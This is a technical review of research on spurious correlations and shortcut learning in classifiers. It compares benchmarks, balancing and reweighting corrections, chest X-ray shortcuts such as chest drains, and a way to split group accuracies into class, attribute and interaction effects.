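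The study also tested general models, such as CLIP and GPT-4o, which classified the images without training on them and so could not learn the constructed correlations. Even with pretraining, most of the trained methods did worse than the general models under shifts that included a spurious correlation, but most did better under the other shifts. The general models averaged 82.3% on the constructed datasets but only 32.2% on the natural ones. They date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

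### Why the conclusions differ

The table compares the three studies.

| | Wiles and colleagues, 2021 | Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Jeon and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 19 | 20 | 26 |
| Datasets | 6, with constructed shifts | 12, most with several mechanisms or natural imbalances | 8, of which 5 have constructed shifts |
| Main score | average accuracy, all combinations equally common | WGA | average accuracy, all combinations equally common in the constructed datasets |
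| Class imbalance as a separate shift | no | yes | no |
| Pretraining | one of the methods | part of nearly every model | compared with random weights |
| Standard augmentation | one of the methods | not compared | one of the methods |

Wiles and colleagues looked for a method that was consistently best across shifts, while Jeon and colleagues looked for methods that consistently improved performance. Their conclusions do not contradict each other, because a method can help under every shift without being the best under any. Both found that pretraining and simple augmentation often help and that more specialised algorithms bring limited gains.

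The greater conflict is with Yang and colleagues, and the choice of methods explains part of it. Most of the algorithms in SubpopBench change the sampling, the weights or the loss, which has no effect if there is nothing to balance. Its general image-mixing method, Mixup, gained 8.4 points on Waterbirds but lost 4.3 on CheXpert, and its average over all datasets was 60.0%, almost the same as ERM. SubpopBench does not compare standard augmentations such as random colour changes. When Yang and colleagues varied the pretraining data, they too found benefits under more than one mechanism.

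Which method looks better also depends on the score. In Pan and colleagues' model of the class-imbalance set, balancing the classes raises WGA by 18.3 points but average accuracy over the groups by only 5.9, because landbirds lose some accuracy. For the spurious-correlation set, balancing the groups raises WGA by 13.4 points and the average by 4.4. A method that made every group 5 points more accurate would raise both scores by 5, so it would look about as good as balancing on average accuracy but much worse on WGA.

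Together, these studies suggest that methods that make a network better at recognising the core features often help under several mechanisms. Methods that change the proportions of the training data help only if they change the proportion that causes the problem. That would explain why class balancing helped so much on CheXpert and so little on MultiNLI, but nobody has yet tested both kinds of method under all four mechanisms with the same metric.

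### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

Bell and colleagues examined the published SubpopBench scores in 2024 and found that a method's performance on Waterbirds can be a poor guide for a developer who wants to correct a spurious correlation. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Across all methods, scores on these two datasets were negatively correlated, and even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA had only a mild positive correlation.

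This result depends on the setting. Bell and colleagues give average scores of 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, which are higher than the 74.4% and 31.5% in SubpopBench's main table, where attributes are unknown. Their scores must come from another setting, presumably the one in which the algorithms know the attributes. In the main table, DFR has the highest score on both datasets, and the correlation between the methods' scores on the two datasets drops from about 0.4 to −0.1 without it. The worst group in NICO++ may also contain only a few images, which would make the ranking of methods there unreliable in any setting.

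Bell and colleagues propose three conditions that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet:

1. **ERM failure.** A model trained with ERM should be much less accurate on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of WGA across methods.
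3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree most with benchmarks on which a spurious correlation causes a similar amount of difficulty. They measure how quickly agreement falls as the difference in difficulty grows.

ImageNetBG fails all three conditions. ERM's group accuracies differ by a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, and the methods' scores by 2.2 points. MultiNLI meets the first two but not the third, with a convergent validity of −0.04, compared with 0.41 for Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues do not fault MultiNLI for this, since its creators did not design it to test spurious correlations.

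Meeting these conditions does not prove that a spurious correlation causes the differences. CheXpert has the largest differences between methods of all the benchmarks, at 22.9 points, and the second largest between groups, at 31.5, but its attribute is almost unrelated to the label, and most of its gains come from class balancing. Any dataset would meet the first two conditions if it had a rare class with low accuracy and some methods corrected for it. Only the third condition refers to the spurious correlation, and it depends on how difficulty is measured.

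### What the statistic K measures

Bell and colleagues measure this difficulty with the statistic

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},M_{RW})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}\mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}},M_{ERM})}.$$

Here $X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{ERM}$ is the ERM network and $M_{RW}$ is the group-weighted one. The reasoning is that group weights penalise using the correlation, so a large $K$ means the correlation made the task harder.

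But group weights also correct class imbalance, which can change the ideal classifier's odds for the blurred waterbird on land. After training on the spurious-correlation set, the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Group weights raise it to 80%, so $K$, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first, is 0.96. The class-imbalance set gives the same two probabilities and therefore the same $K$. For the attribute-imbalance set, both probabilities are 80% and $K$ is zero.

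This would explain why CheXpert and Waterbirds have almost the same $K$ (1.35 and 1.32), although only Waterbirds has a strong correlation. The claim that $K$ reflects class imbalance is an inference from the values in Bell and colleagues' paper and the correlation measures in Yang and colleagues' paper, and it appears in neither paper.

Bell and colleagues' checks do not settle this question, because they did not vary the class proportions separately. They got almost the same values of $K$ (correlation 0.97) when they replaced the weighted network with one trained by group DRO, but group DRO also counteracts class imbalance.

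One of their new datasets, Animals vs. Plants, shows that unequal classes do not always produce a high $K$. It has exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but its attribute is the region where the photograph was taken (Europe or Asia) instead of the background. A simple classifier could not predict the region better than chance, so the correlation is hard to exploit. The dataset's $K$ is only 0.22, even though one class is 3.3 times as large as the other.

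Class proportions matter mainly when an image is ambiguous, and most photographs clearly show either an animal or a plant. If the image favours the rarer class by 99 to 1, a class ratio of 3.3 to 1 lowers the probability of that class only from 99% to 97%, so $K$ is 0.02. In CheXpert, the ratio is about 9 to 1 and the scans are much harder to classify. $K$ therefore seems to combine the effects of the correlation and the class proportions, and both effects depend on how hard the images are to classify.

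Bell and colleagues also suggest using $K$ to choose a method for a new dataset, by finding the benchmark with the closest $K$ and taking the method that did best there. For CelebA, the closest benchmark was CheXpert, whose best method was CBLoss, a loss designed for class imbalance. CBLoss reached 87.4% WGA on CelebA, compared with 87.2% for group DRO, the best method on average over all benchmarks. Over eight datasets, choosing by the closest benchmark instead of the best overall average raised WGA by a mean of only about 0.3 points, and on MetaShift it lowered WGA by 3.6 points.

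### Shortcut corrections with little data

A more recent comparison keeps the classes equal and changes how the attribute is distributed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five corrections on small image datasets with very strong correlations. They made two versions of four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images:

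| Version | Class A, attribute absent | Class A, attribute present | Class B, attribute absent | Class B, attribute present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Asymmetric | 25% | 25% | 49% | 1% |

Both versions have classes of equal size, so class balancing would change nothing. The symmetric version has a Cramér's V of 0.96, and its attribute values are equally common. The asymmetric version has a weaker spurious correlation, with a V of 0.55, and some attribute imbalance, since the attribute is present in only 26% of the images.

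The first task was to classify the brightness of a square, with the brightness of the background as the attribute. Two tasks used CelebA photographs. One was to classify smiles, with the opacity of an added watermark as the attribute, and the other was to classify blond hair, with the person's sex as the attribute. The task in Camelyon17 was to classify tumours, with the hospital as the attribute. A fifth dataset, Follicles, kept its natural proportions. Its task was to tell two stages of ovarian follicles apart, with their size as the attribute.

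Delzer and Bender first trained a ResNet-18 network with ERM from random weights on each dataset, then applied each correction to that network. DFR refitted the final layer, and group DRO continued training the whole network. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both first find the direction in the features that corresponds to the attribute. P-ClArC then removes this direction from the features of every image, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Hackstein and Bender also tested, adds altered images labelled by an expert.

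The table shows the results averaged over the four datasets with two versions. All methods except CFKD used the true attribute labels.

| Correction | Average over groups, symmetric | Average over groups, asymmetric | WGA, symmetric | WGA, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 70% | 14% | 24% |
| DFR | 61% | 73% | 24% | 38% |
| Group DRO | 66% | 75% | 37% | 55% |
| P-ClArC | 73% | 77% | 42% | 50% |
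| RR-ClArC | 76% | 82% | 53% | 67% |
| CFKD | 83% | 85% | 59% | 67% |

The corrections rank in the same order in both versions by average accuracy over the groups. By worst-group accuracy, the order changes slightly, with group DRO overtaking P-ClArC in the asymmetric version. Delzer and Bender likewise found no clear sign that any method suits one version better. These results support the claim that gains carry over, but only between two forms of spurious correlation.

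Results on individual datasets were less consistent. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, counting the two versions separately, and the second highest on two more. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, however, neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC improved the average, and CFKD reduced WGA from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR had the highest average there, and group DRO had the highest WGA. Only group DRO and P-ClArC improved the average on all nine datasets.

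CFKD also had an advantage over the others because, as in Hackstein and Bender's experiments, its "expert" was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Bender apparently also helped develop the method, so an independent replication would be useful.

DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender, to treat all methods equally, gave it no additional images, so it had to reuse training images. Where the smallest group had only eight images, DFR refitted the final layer on 32. On Follicles, where it had 372 images, it raised the average from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%, and had the highest WGA of all the methods. Its low rank elsewhere may therefore be due more to the amount of data than to the method.

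The validation sets were even smaller, with two images in each of the smallest groups, so the measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender used these sets to choose the settings for most methods and consider the choice unreliable. On the symmetric version of the squares dataset, group DRO averaged 64.2% with automatically generated attribute labels, which contain errors, and 61.3% with the true ones. A difference of a few points between corrections is therefore weak evidence here that one works better than another.

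## When the groups or the balancing miss the cause

Most of the corrections that Delzer and Bender compared used labels for the attribute behind the spurious correlation. Developers often have labels for a different attribute, such as a patient's sex, and notice that a model is less accurate for one group. The cause may be something unlabelled, in which case balancing the labelled groups does not remove it.

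### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

The gap in chest X-ray models' performance between men and women remained when Weng and colleagues changed the share of women in the training set or cropped the breasts out of the images. For pneumothorax, the models performed better on men in the NIH data but better on women in CheXpert, which is hard to explain by anatomy.

Three of the same researchers then looked for the cause without choosing an attribute in advance. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used a slice discovery method, which searches for kinds of image that a classifier handles badly:

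1. Take the features that the classifier computes for each image and compress them to 128 numbers.
2. Sort similar images into clusters, keeping images with and without the disease apart.
3. Rank the clusters by the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (0 or 1).
4. Compare the best and worst clusters to see how their images differ.

For pneumothorax, the clusters differed in how many images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The classifier was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was visible, in both datasets, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had the disease. Drains were also unevenly distributed between the sexes:

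| Images | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures would explain why the gap changes direction. In the NIH data, the shortcut helps the classifier detect a larger share of ill men than of ill women. In CheXpert, it helps equally for ill men and ill women but causes more false alarms for men. A classifier that used only the presence of a drain would have an AUROC of about 64% for men and 68% for women on CheXpert.

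Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing performance on men and women in two CheXpert test sets. Performance differed significantly between the sexes in the set with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not in the set where drains were equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). The test identified a cause of the difference but did not change the classifier, which still relied on drains.

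The evidence is weaker for the NIH data, where Weng and colleagues found the larger gap. Nobody had labelled drains in the NIH images without pneumothorax, so a balanced test was impossible. The best and worst clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases, and non-experts supplied some of the drain labels.

The method also suggested a shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among images without atelectasis, ECG cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst cluster but only 10% of a sample from the best. Among images with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. We would expect this pattern if the classifier treated cables as a sign of disease. But Olesen and colleagues did not evaluate the classifier on a test set balanced for cables, so the claim that cables cause the gap between the sexes remains a hypothesis.

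### Balancing the wrong groups

The chest-drain case inspired a controlled experiment on how the choice of groups affects a correction. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built four datasets, each with a label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even or odd digit | background colour | digit colour |
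| CheXpert | fluid around the lungs | pacemaker | sex |
| CelebA | blond hair | perceived gender | smiling |
| CivilComments | toxic comment | mention of gender | mention of religion |

The spurious attribute agreed with the label in 95% of training examples with one value of the second attribute and in 80% of those with the other. On CheXpert, for example, a pacemaker predicted the diagnosis more reliably for one sex than for the other. The second attribute was unrelated to the label. In the test set, all eight combinations of the label and the two attributes were equally common.

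Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models using ERM and four corrections. Group DRO and resampling change the weight of each group. DomainInd trains a separate final classifier for each group, and CFair pushes the features of different groups to be alike.

The ERM results show how easily a developer could pick the wrong groups. On CheXpert validation data, which had the same correlations as the training data, accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes and by only 5.8 between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the balanced test set, the difference was 5.2 points for sex and 22.0 for pacemakers. A developer who saw only the validation results would probably have balanced the data by sex.

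The next table shows test results for the second attribute, averaged over the four datasets and the two weighting methods. The last column shows how far the weighted training proportions remain from the test proportions.

| Groups balanced | Accuracy on the worse value | Gap between the values | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points | 0.527 |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points | 0.527 |
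| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points | 0.527 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points | 0.527 |
| Aligned and conflicting examples | 77.2% | 4.0 points | 0.113 |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points | 0.113 |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points | 0 |

Grouping by the spurious attribute and the label therefore gave better results for the second attribute than grouping by the second attribute itself. Overall performance followed the same pattern. Depending on the groups, a correction could raise AUROC by more than 7 points over ERM or lower it by as much as 14 points, as with CFair on MNIST. Grouping by the second attribute alone lowered AUROC in 10 of 16 experiments.

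The table gives only weak evidence that the wrong groups hurt performance, since the averages with those groups are about 1 point below ERM and the standard deviations are 2 to 4 points. Random groups did just as badly, so the methods themselves may cause the loss. The gain of 7 to 9 points from suitable groups is much clearer.

### Why the gap and the remedy can need different groups

Suppose a model is equally accurate on aligned examples of both sexes, and equally accurate on conflicting ones. If a share $p_s$ of the examples for sex $s$ is aligned, its accuracy for that sex is

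$$\text{Acc}_s=p_s\,\text{Acc}_{\text{aligned}}+(1-p_s)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}}.$$

With 96% accuracy on aligned examples and 30% on conflicting ones, the model is right for 92.7% of the sex whose examples are 95% aligned and 82.8% of the sex whose examples are 80% aligned. The gap is the difference between the alignment rates multiplied by the difference between the accuracies, or 0.15 × 66 = 9.9 points. It closes if the alignment rates become equal, which resembles what Olesen and colleagues did to their test set, or if the model becomes equally accurate on aligned and conflicting examples. Balancing the number of examples from each sex in training doesn't equalize the alignment rates or the accuracies.

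A gap can also remain when the alignment rates are equal, as they were in Alloula and colleagues' test sets. On MNIST, ERM's accuracy still differed by 19.4 points between the two digit colours. The network's input included the digit's colour, so it may have learned to rely more on the background for the colour with the stronger correlation.

Alloula and colleagues explain the differences between groupings by whether weights on the groups can reproduce the test proportions. The weights apply to whole groups, so they cannot change the mix inside a group. For the eight combinations of label and attributes, each with a share of 1/8 at test, the divergence is

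$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac18\ln\frac{1/8}{q_j},$$

where $q_j$ is the share of combination $j$ in the weighted training data. The paper prints the Kullback–Leibler divergence with its two distributions the other way round, but this version gives its published values. The training shares below show where those values come from.

| Groups balanced | First sex, aligned | First sex, conflicting | Second sex, aligned | Second sex, conflicting |
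|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or sex | 47.5% | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Spurious attribute and label | 27.1% | 10% | 22.9% | 40% |
| All three | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The data already has equal numbers of each sex, so balancing by sex changes nothing. Balancing the spurious attribute and the label removes their overall correlation but not the correlation within each sex. The attribute then matches the label for 73% of the first sex and 36% of the second, and these opposite correlations cancel out. A network that can distinguish the sexes could still use both correlations, which is a good reason to balance all three variables if all three are labelled.

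The divergence correlated strongly with test AUROC, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97. But most groupings have a divergence close to either 0.527 or 0.113, so the coefficients mainly reflect the difference between two clusters of results. The calculation also requires the spurious attribute and the test proportions, which a developer facing an unexplained gap doesn't know.

Splitting groups more finely made no significant difference, so adding an attribute seems to carry little risk, at least while each group still has enough examples. Errors in the attribute labels reduced the benefit once they affected more than 10% of examples, but group DRO and resampling still beat ERM when errors affected half the labels.

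These experiments used stronger correlations than the case that inspired them. In an equal mix of CheXpert images with and without pneumothorax, a drain's presence would match the diagnosis about two thirds of the time, compared with 80% and 95% in the experiment. Alloula and colleagues found similar trends on MNIST at 70% and 85%. But *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) found no substantial gains from correction on a version of MNIST until the correlation exceeded 85%. At 95%, most methods gained about 5 to 10 points of AUROC. A correction that works in these experiments may therefore make less difference in a hospital.

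### When balancing the right attribute is not enough

Balancing can fail even when the developer has labelled an attribute that really is spurious. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) explains why using causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two variables can be associated without either causing the other, for example because they share a hidden cause.

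Schrouff and colleagues study joint balancing, which weights an example with label $y$ and attribute $a$ by

$$w(y,a)=\frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)}.$$

This makes label and attribute independent but keeps their overall proportions. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and each landbird on land a weight of 0.78. Waterbirds would still make up 23% of the data.

They prove that the best model for the balanced data is robust if the original training data meet two conditions:

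1. Within each class, the core features do not depend on the attribute.
2. Among examples with the same attribute value, the rest of the input does not depend on the label or the core features.

"Robust" here means that the expected loss stays the same no matter how strongly the attribute and label are correlated at test time, and that no other model does better. Waterbirds should roughly meet both conditions, because its creators chose each background according to the label. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The network must also be able to separate the core features from the rest, which balancing cannot guarantee.

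Schrouff and colleagues tested four causal structures in 2024. Three used MNIST digits with added colours or marks, and the fourth used Amazon reviews. For the reviews, the model predicted whether readers found a review helpful, and the attribute was an artificial change to common words. In all the test sets below, attribute and label are uncorrelated.

| Structure | Training data | Average accuracy | WGA |
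|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes core features | original | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Label causes core features | jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| The same, with another spurious attribute | jointly balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| The same, with a feature that depends on both label and attribute | jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Core features cause label (reviews) | class-balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Core features cause label (reviews) | jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

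In the third row, the second spurious attribute, a green cross in one of two corners, still helps predict the label after balancing because the weights don't account for it. In the fourth row, the colour of the added noise also helps predict the label after balancing, because it depends on both the label and the attribute.

Balancing can create a dependence, as in the reviews example. Here the text influences the label, because readers vote after reading. Suppose half of 1,000 reviews are informative and, independently, half come from a section of the website where readers vote generously. The spurious attribute is a formatting style that appears only in that section.

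| Reviews | Number | Voted helpful | Voted unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, with the style | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Informative, without the style | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Uninformative, with the style | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Uninformative, without the style | 250 | 25 | 225 |

The style accompanies 325 of the 500 helpful reviews and 175 of the 500 unhelpful ones. Joint balancing therefore multiplies helpful reviews with the style and unhelpful reviews without it by 0.77, and all the others by 1.43. Before balancing, 50% of reviews were informative, both with and without the style. Afterwards, the figures are 42% with the style and 58% without it. Balancing has made the style independent of the vote but correlated it with the quality of the text.

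This matters when a developer combines balancing with regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss. A common penalty discourages the model's output from depending on the attribute. In the original reviews, informative text is equally common with and without the style, so a model can avoid the penalty and still use the text fully. After balancing, any model that uses the text gives different average outputs for reviews with and without the style, so the penalty makes it discard useful information.

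Schrouff and colleagues observed this conflict on the Amazon reviews. With the original data, a medium or strong penalty made accuracy nearly constant across test sets with different correlations. With jointly balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more, and accuracy was lower overall at similar penalty strengths.

On the MNIST tasks, a penalty that makes outputs independent of the attribute within each class greatly improved WGA on balanced data when one feature depended on both label and attribute. When there was a second spurious attribute, the penalty lowered WGA to chance, probably because the model switched to relying on the green cross. Combining balancing with this penalty can therefore help or harm depending on the causal structure, which can't be determined from the group counts.

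### Several spurious attributes

A second spurious attribute is probably the most common of these problems, since photographs contain many details besides their main subject. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found a previously unnoticed one in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the validation images, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

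*A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduced UrbanCars, where a model must classify cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as trucks. Each image shows a car on an urban or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background conflicts in 4.75%, only the object conflicts in 4.75%, and both conflict in 0.25%. The paper's supplement lists 4,000 training images per class, so the classes are balanced, but both the background and the object conflict in only about 10 images per class.

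Li and colleagues then applied corrections using labels for only one of the two attributes. The table gives accuracies calculated from their published gaps and averaged over the two classes.

| Method | Labelled attribute | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none in training | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Group DRO | background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
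| Group subsampling | background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Group subsampling | object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Group DRO | both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With background labels, group subsampling nearly doubled accuracy on the hardest images, where both attributes conflict, but lowered it by 30 points on images where only the object conflicts. This loss would not show up in worst-group accuracy (WGA), because ERM is by far the least accurate on images where both conflict. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate gap for each attribute.

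Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. JTT uses a first model's errors to weight the training examples. On UrbanCars, that model relied mainly on the background after one pass through the data, and about equally on the background and the object after two. When the first model was trained for one pass, JTT reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points but increased the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, it reduced the object gap to 5.3 but increased the background gap to 23.3.

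Li and colleagues interpret these results as greater reliance on the remaining attribute. Alavi (2026) shows in *Peel, Don't Whack* that accuracy can fall even if that reliance stays the same. In Alavi's linear model, the core features and each spurious attribute raise the correct label's score when they agree with that label and lower it when they conflict. The size of each contribution is its log-odds in training, which is 2.9 for an attribute that matches the label 95% of the time. If the core features contribute 4.0, the total scores are as follows:

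| Images | Using both attributes | After removing reliance on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both match | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Only background conflicts | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Only object conflicts | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Both conflict | −1.9 | 1.1 |

A positive score gives the right label, and a higher score leaves more margin for an unclear image. When only the object conflicts, the matching background compensates for it. Removing reliance on the background ends this compensation, so the score falls from 4.0 to 1.1 although the object's contribution has not changed. The lowest score still rises, and Alavi proves that in this model WGA never falls as the developer removes more attributes.

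The model also implies that, once the background no longer matters, accuracy on images with an object conflict should be the same for either background. The UrbanCars results fit this well. After group subsampling by background, the two accuracies were 56.2% and 56.8%, and after subsampling by object, the corresponding accuracies were 32.9% and 30.7%. But the calculated scores are too favourable to explain such low accuracies. Subsampling also discards most of the training images, and the network may have come to rely more on the remaining attribute.

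Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious attribute. He trained on edited images in which the background, the watermark or both were random, rather than balancing groups. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label, but raised WGA from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both raised WGA to 98.2%. In a harder test with eight artificial attributes, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four conflicted with the label.

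The theory assumes that the spurious attributes are independent of each other within each class, but real attributes often are not. Alavi used AI tools to develop the proofs and run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable. *MiMu* (2025), which studies several shortcuts in transformer networks, finds that combining a strong and a weak shortcut can give intermediate performance, and describes their interaction as unknown.

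Corrections can reduce a model's reliance on several attributes at once if the developer knows what they are. Li and colleagues' own method trains one final layer for each kind of altered image and combines their predictions. It reduced the UrbanCars gaps to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The method doesn't need attribute labels for individual images, but someone still has to name the attributes and find a way to alter them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can make models rely on unknown ones, and that the usual evaluations check only the known ones.

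## How to tell which mechanism produced a gain

Even when a developer has labelled the right attribute, a higher worst-group accuracy does not show what changed in the model. The developer can narrow down the explanation by comparing the accuracies of all the groups, which most evaluations already compute, and narrow it further by retraining the model with different weights. But to find out whether the model still relies on the attribute, the developer has to change the attribute and see whether the prediction changes.

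### Splitting four group accuracies

Write $A_{ya}$ for the accuracy on examples with label $y$ and attribute $a$, numbered so that the attribute points to the right label when $y=a$. In Waterbirds, 0 stands for landbirds and for land, and 1 for waterbirds and for water. The four accuracies give a mean and three differences:

$$\begin{aligned}
m&=\tfrac14(A_{00}+A_{01}+A_{10}+A_{11}) &&\text{(mean)}\\
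C&=\tfrac12(A_{00}+A_{01})-\tfrac12(A_{10}+A_{11}) &&\text{(class effect)}\\
T&=\tfrac12(A_{00}+A_{10})-\tfrac12(A_{01}+A_{11}) &&\text{(attribute effect)}\\
I&=\tfrac12(A_{00}+A_{11})-\tfrac12(A_{01}+A_{10}) &&\text{(interaction)}
\end{aligned}$$

The interaction is the accuracy on aligned groups minus the accuracy on conflicting groups. This is the standard analysis of a two-factor experiment, applied to group accuracies. Each group's accuracy equals the mean plus or minus half of each effect. For waterbirds on land, for example, $A_{10}=m-\tfrac12C+\tfrac12T-\tfrac12I$.

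Suppose a model has the accuracies in the first row below. Their mean is 80%, the class effect and the interaction are both 20 points, and the attribute effect is zero. Each of the other rows shows the accuracies after a correction that removes one effect and changes nothing else.

| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
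| Before correction | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Class effect removed | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Interaction removed | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

WGA rises from 60% to 70% both times, but only the second correction makes the model equally accurate on both backgrounds.

When a dataset has only one mechanism, the split can identify it. In Pan and colleagues' model, the class-imbalance set produces a class effect of 24.8 points and no interaction, while the spurious-correlation set produces an interaction of 18.0 points and no class effect. A rare attribute value produces an attribute effect, at least on average over many training sets.

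Le and colleagues published all four accuracies before and after DFR, which refits a network's final layer on group-balanced data. Besides Waterbirds, they used ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images that a model must classify as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch attached to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. They added patches to some malignant images in the validation and test sets.

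The table gives the split calculated from their 2023 results. The class effect is landbirds minus waterbirds, or benign minus malignant. The attribute effect is land minus water, or patch minus no patch.

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | ISIC, ERM | ISIC, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88.9% | 93.6% | 80.9% | 89.5% |
| Class effect | 8.3 | −0.4 | 32.5 | −5.5 |
| Attribute effect | −5.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 15.4 |
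| Interaction | 18.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| WGA | 72.9% | 91.3% | 64.4% | 77.7% |

Le and colleagues report higher figures after DFR, 92.6% and 85.8%, because they keep measuring the group that was worst under ERM, even though a different group is worst after DFR.

On Waterbirds, most of the interaction disappears. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rises by 19.7 points. The smaller interaction contributes 7.5 of these, the higher mean 4.8, the class effect 4.3 and the attribute effect 3.1.

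On ISIC, the interaction starts small and hardly changes. The worst group under ERM is malignant lesions without a patch, an aligned group that a shortcut based on patches should have helped. Its accuracy rises by 21.5 points, of which the change in the class effect contributes 19.0. Benign images outnumber malignant ones by 7.5 to 1 in training, and balancing the groups also balances the classes. Class imbalance therefore explains this gain better than a spurious correlation does.

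### Ceilings, difficulty and chance

The split adds and subtracts accuracies, but no accuracy can exceed 100%. In the ERM results for Waterbirds, land seems 5.3 points harder than water, but landbirds on land were already at 99.6%, which left almost no room for an advantage to show. A developer can reduce this problem by converting each accuracy to standard deviations on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. On that scale, land is 0.16 standard deviations easier than water, and the interaction, at 1.36, is still the largest effect. The conversion gives no finite value for a group with exactly 100% accuracy, such as the benign images with a patch in ISIC.

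Groups can also differ in difficulty. If the landbirds on water belong to species that are hard to recognise, a model that ignores the background will still have an interaction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority group of Waterbirds, and the WGA of most existing methods dropped notably. The pairing of bird and background stayed the same, so WGA must also depend on which species are in the group.

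The three effects are as subject to sampling noise as WGA is. With 500 test images in each group and accuracies near 80%, each effect has a standard error of about 1.8 points, the same as a single group's accuracy. When the smallest group has only two images, as in the validation sets of Delzer and Bender, classifying one of them correctly instead of incorrectly changes each effect by 25 points.

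Variation in the training data is harder to notice. In the earlier example, a sample of 100 birds on water shifted the model's threshold, which helped one class on water and hurt the other. If the shift hurts landbirds, the interaction is 6.8 points, even though the training set has no spurious correlation. Another sample of 100 birds could produce −6.8. Changing only the random starting weights would not reveal this variation, so a developer should average the split over different training samples.

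### A ladder of training controls

Another approach is to train the same network several times, each time with weights that remove a different imbalance. The table below shows how the weights differ, using the Waterbirds training counts. The third column gives the weight of each waterbird on land, and the last two columns give the odds against the right label that remain after weighting.

| Control | Weight of an example | Waterbird on land | Cramér's V afterwards | Odds against waterbirds on land | Odds against landbirds on water |
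|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $1$ | 1 | 0.87 | 62 | 5.7 |
| Class balancing | $1/(2P(y))$ | 2.2 | 0.90 | 19 | 19 |
| Attribute balancing | $1/(2P(a))$ | 0.67 | 0.84 | 62 | 5.7 |
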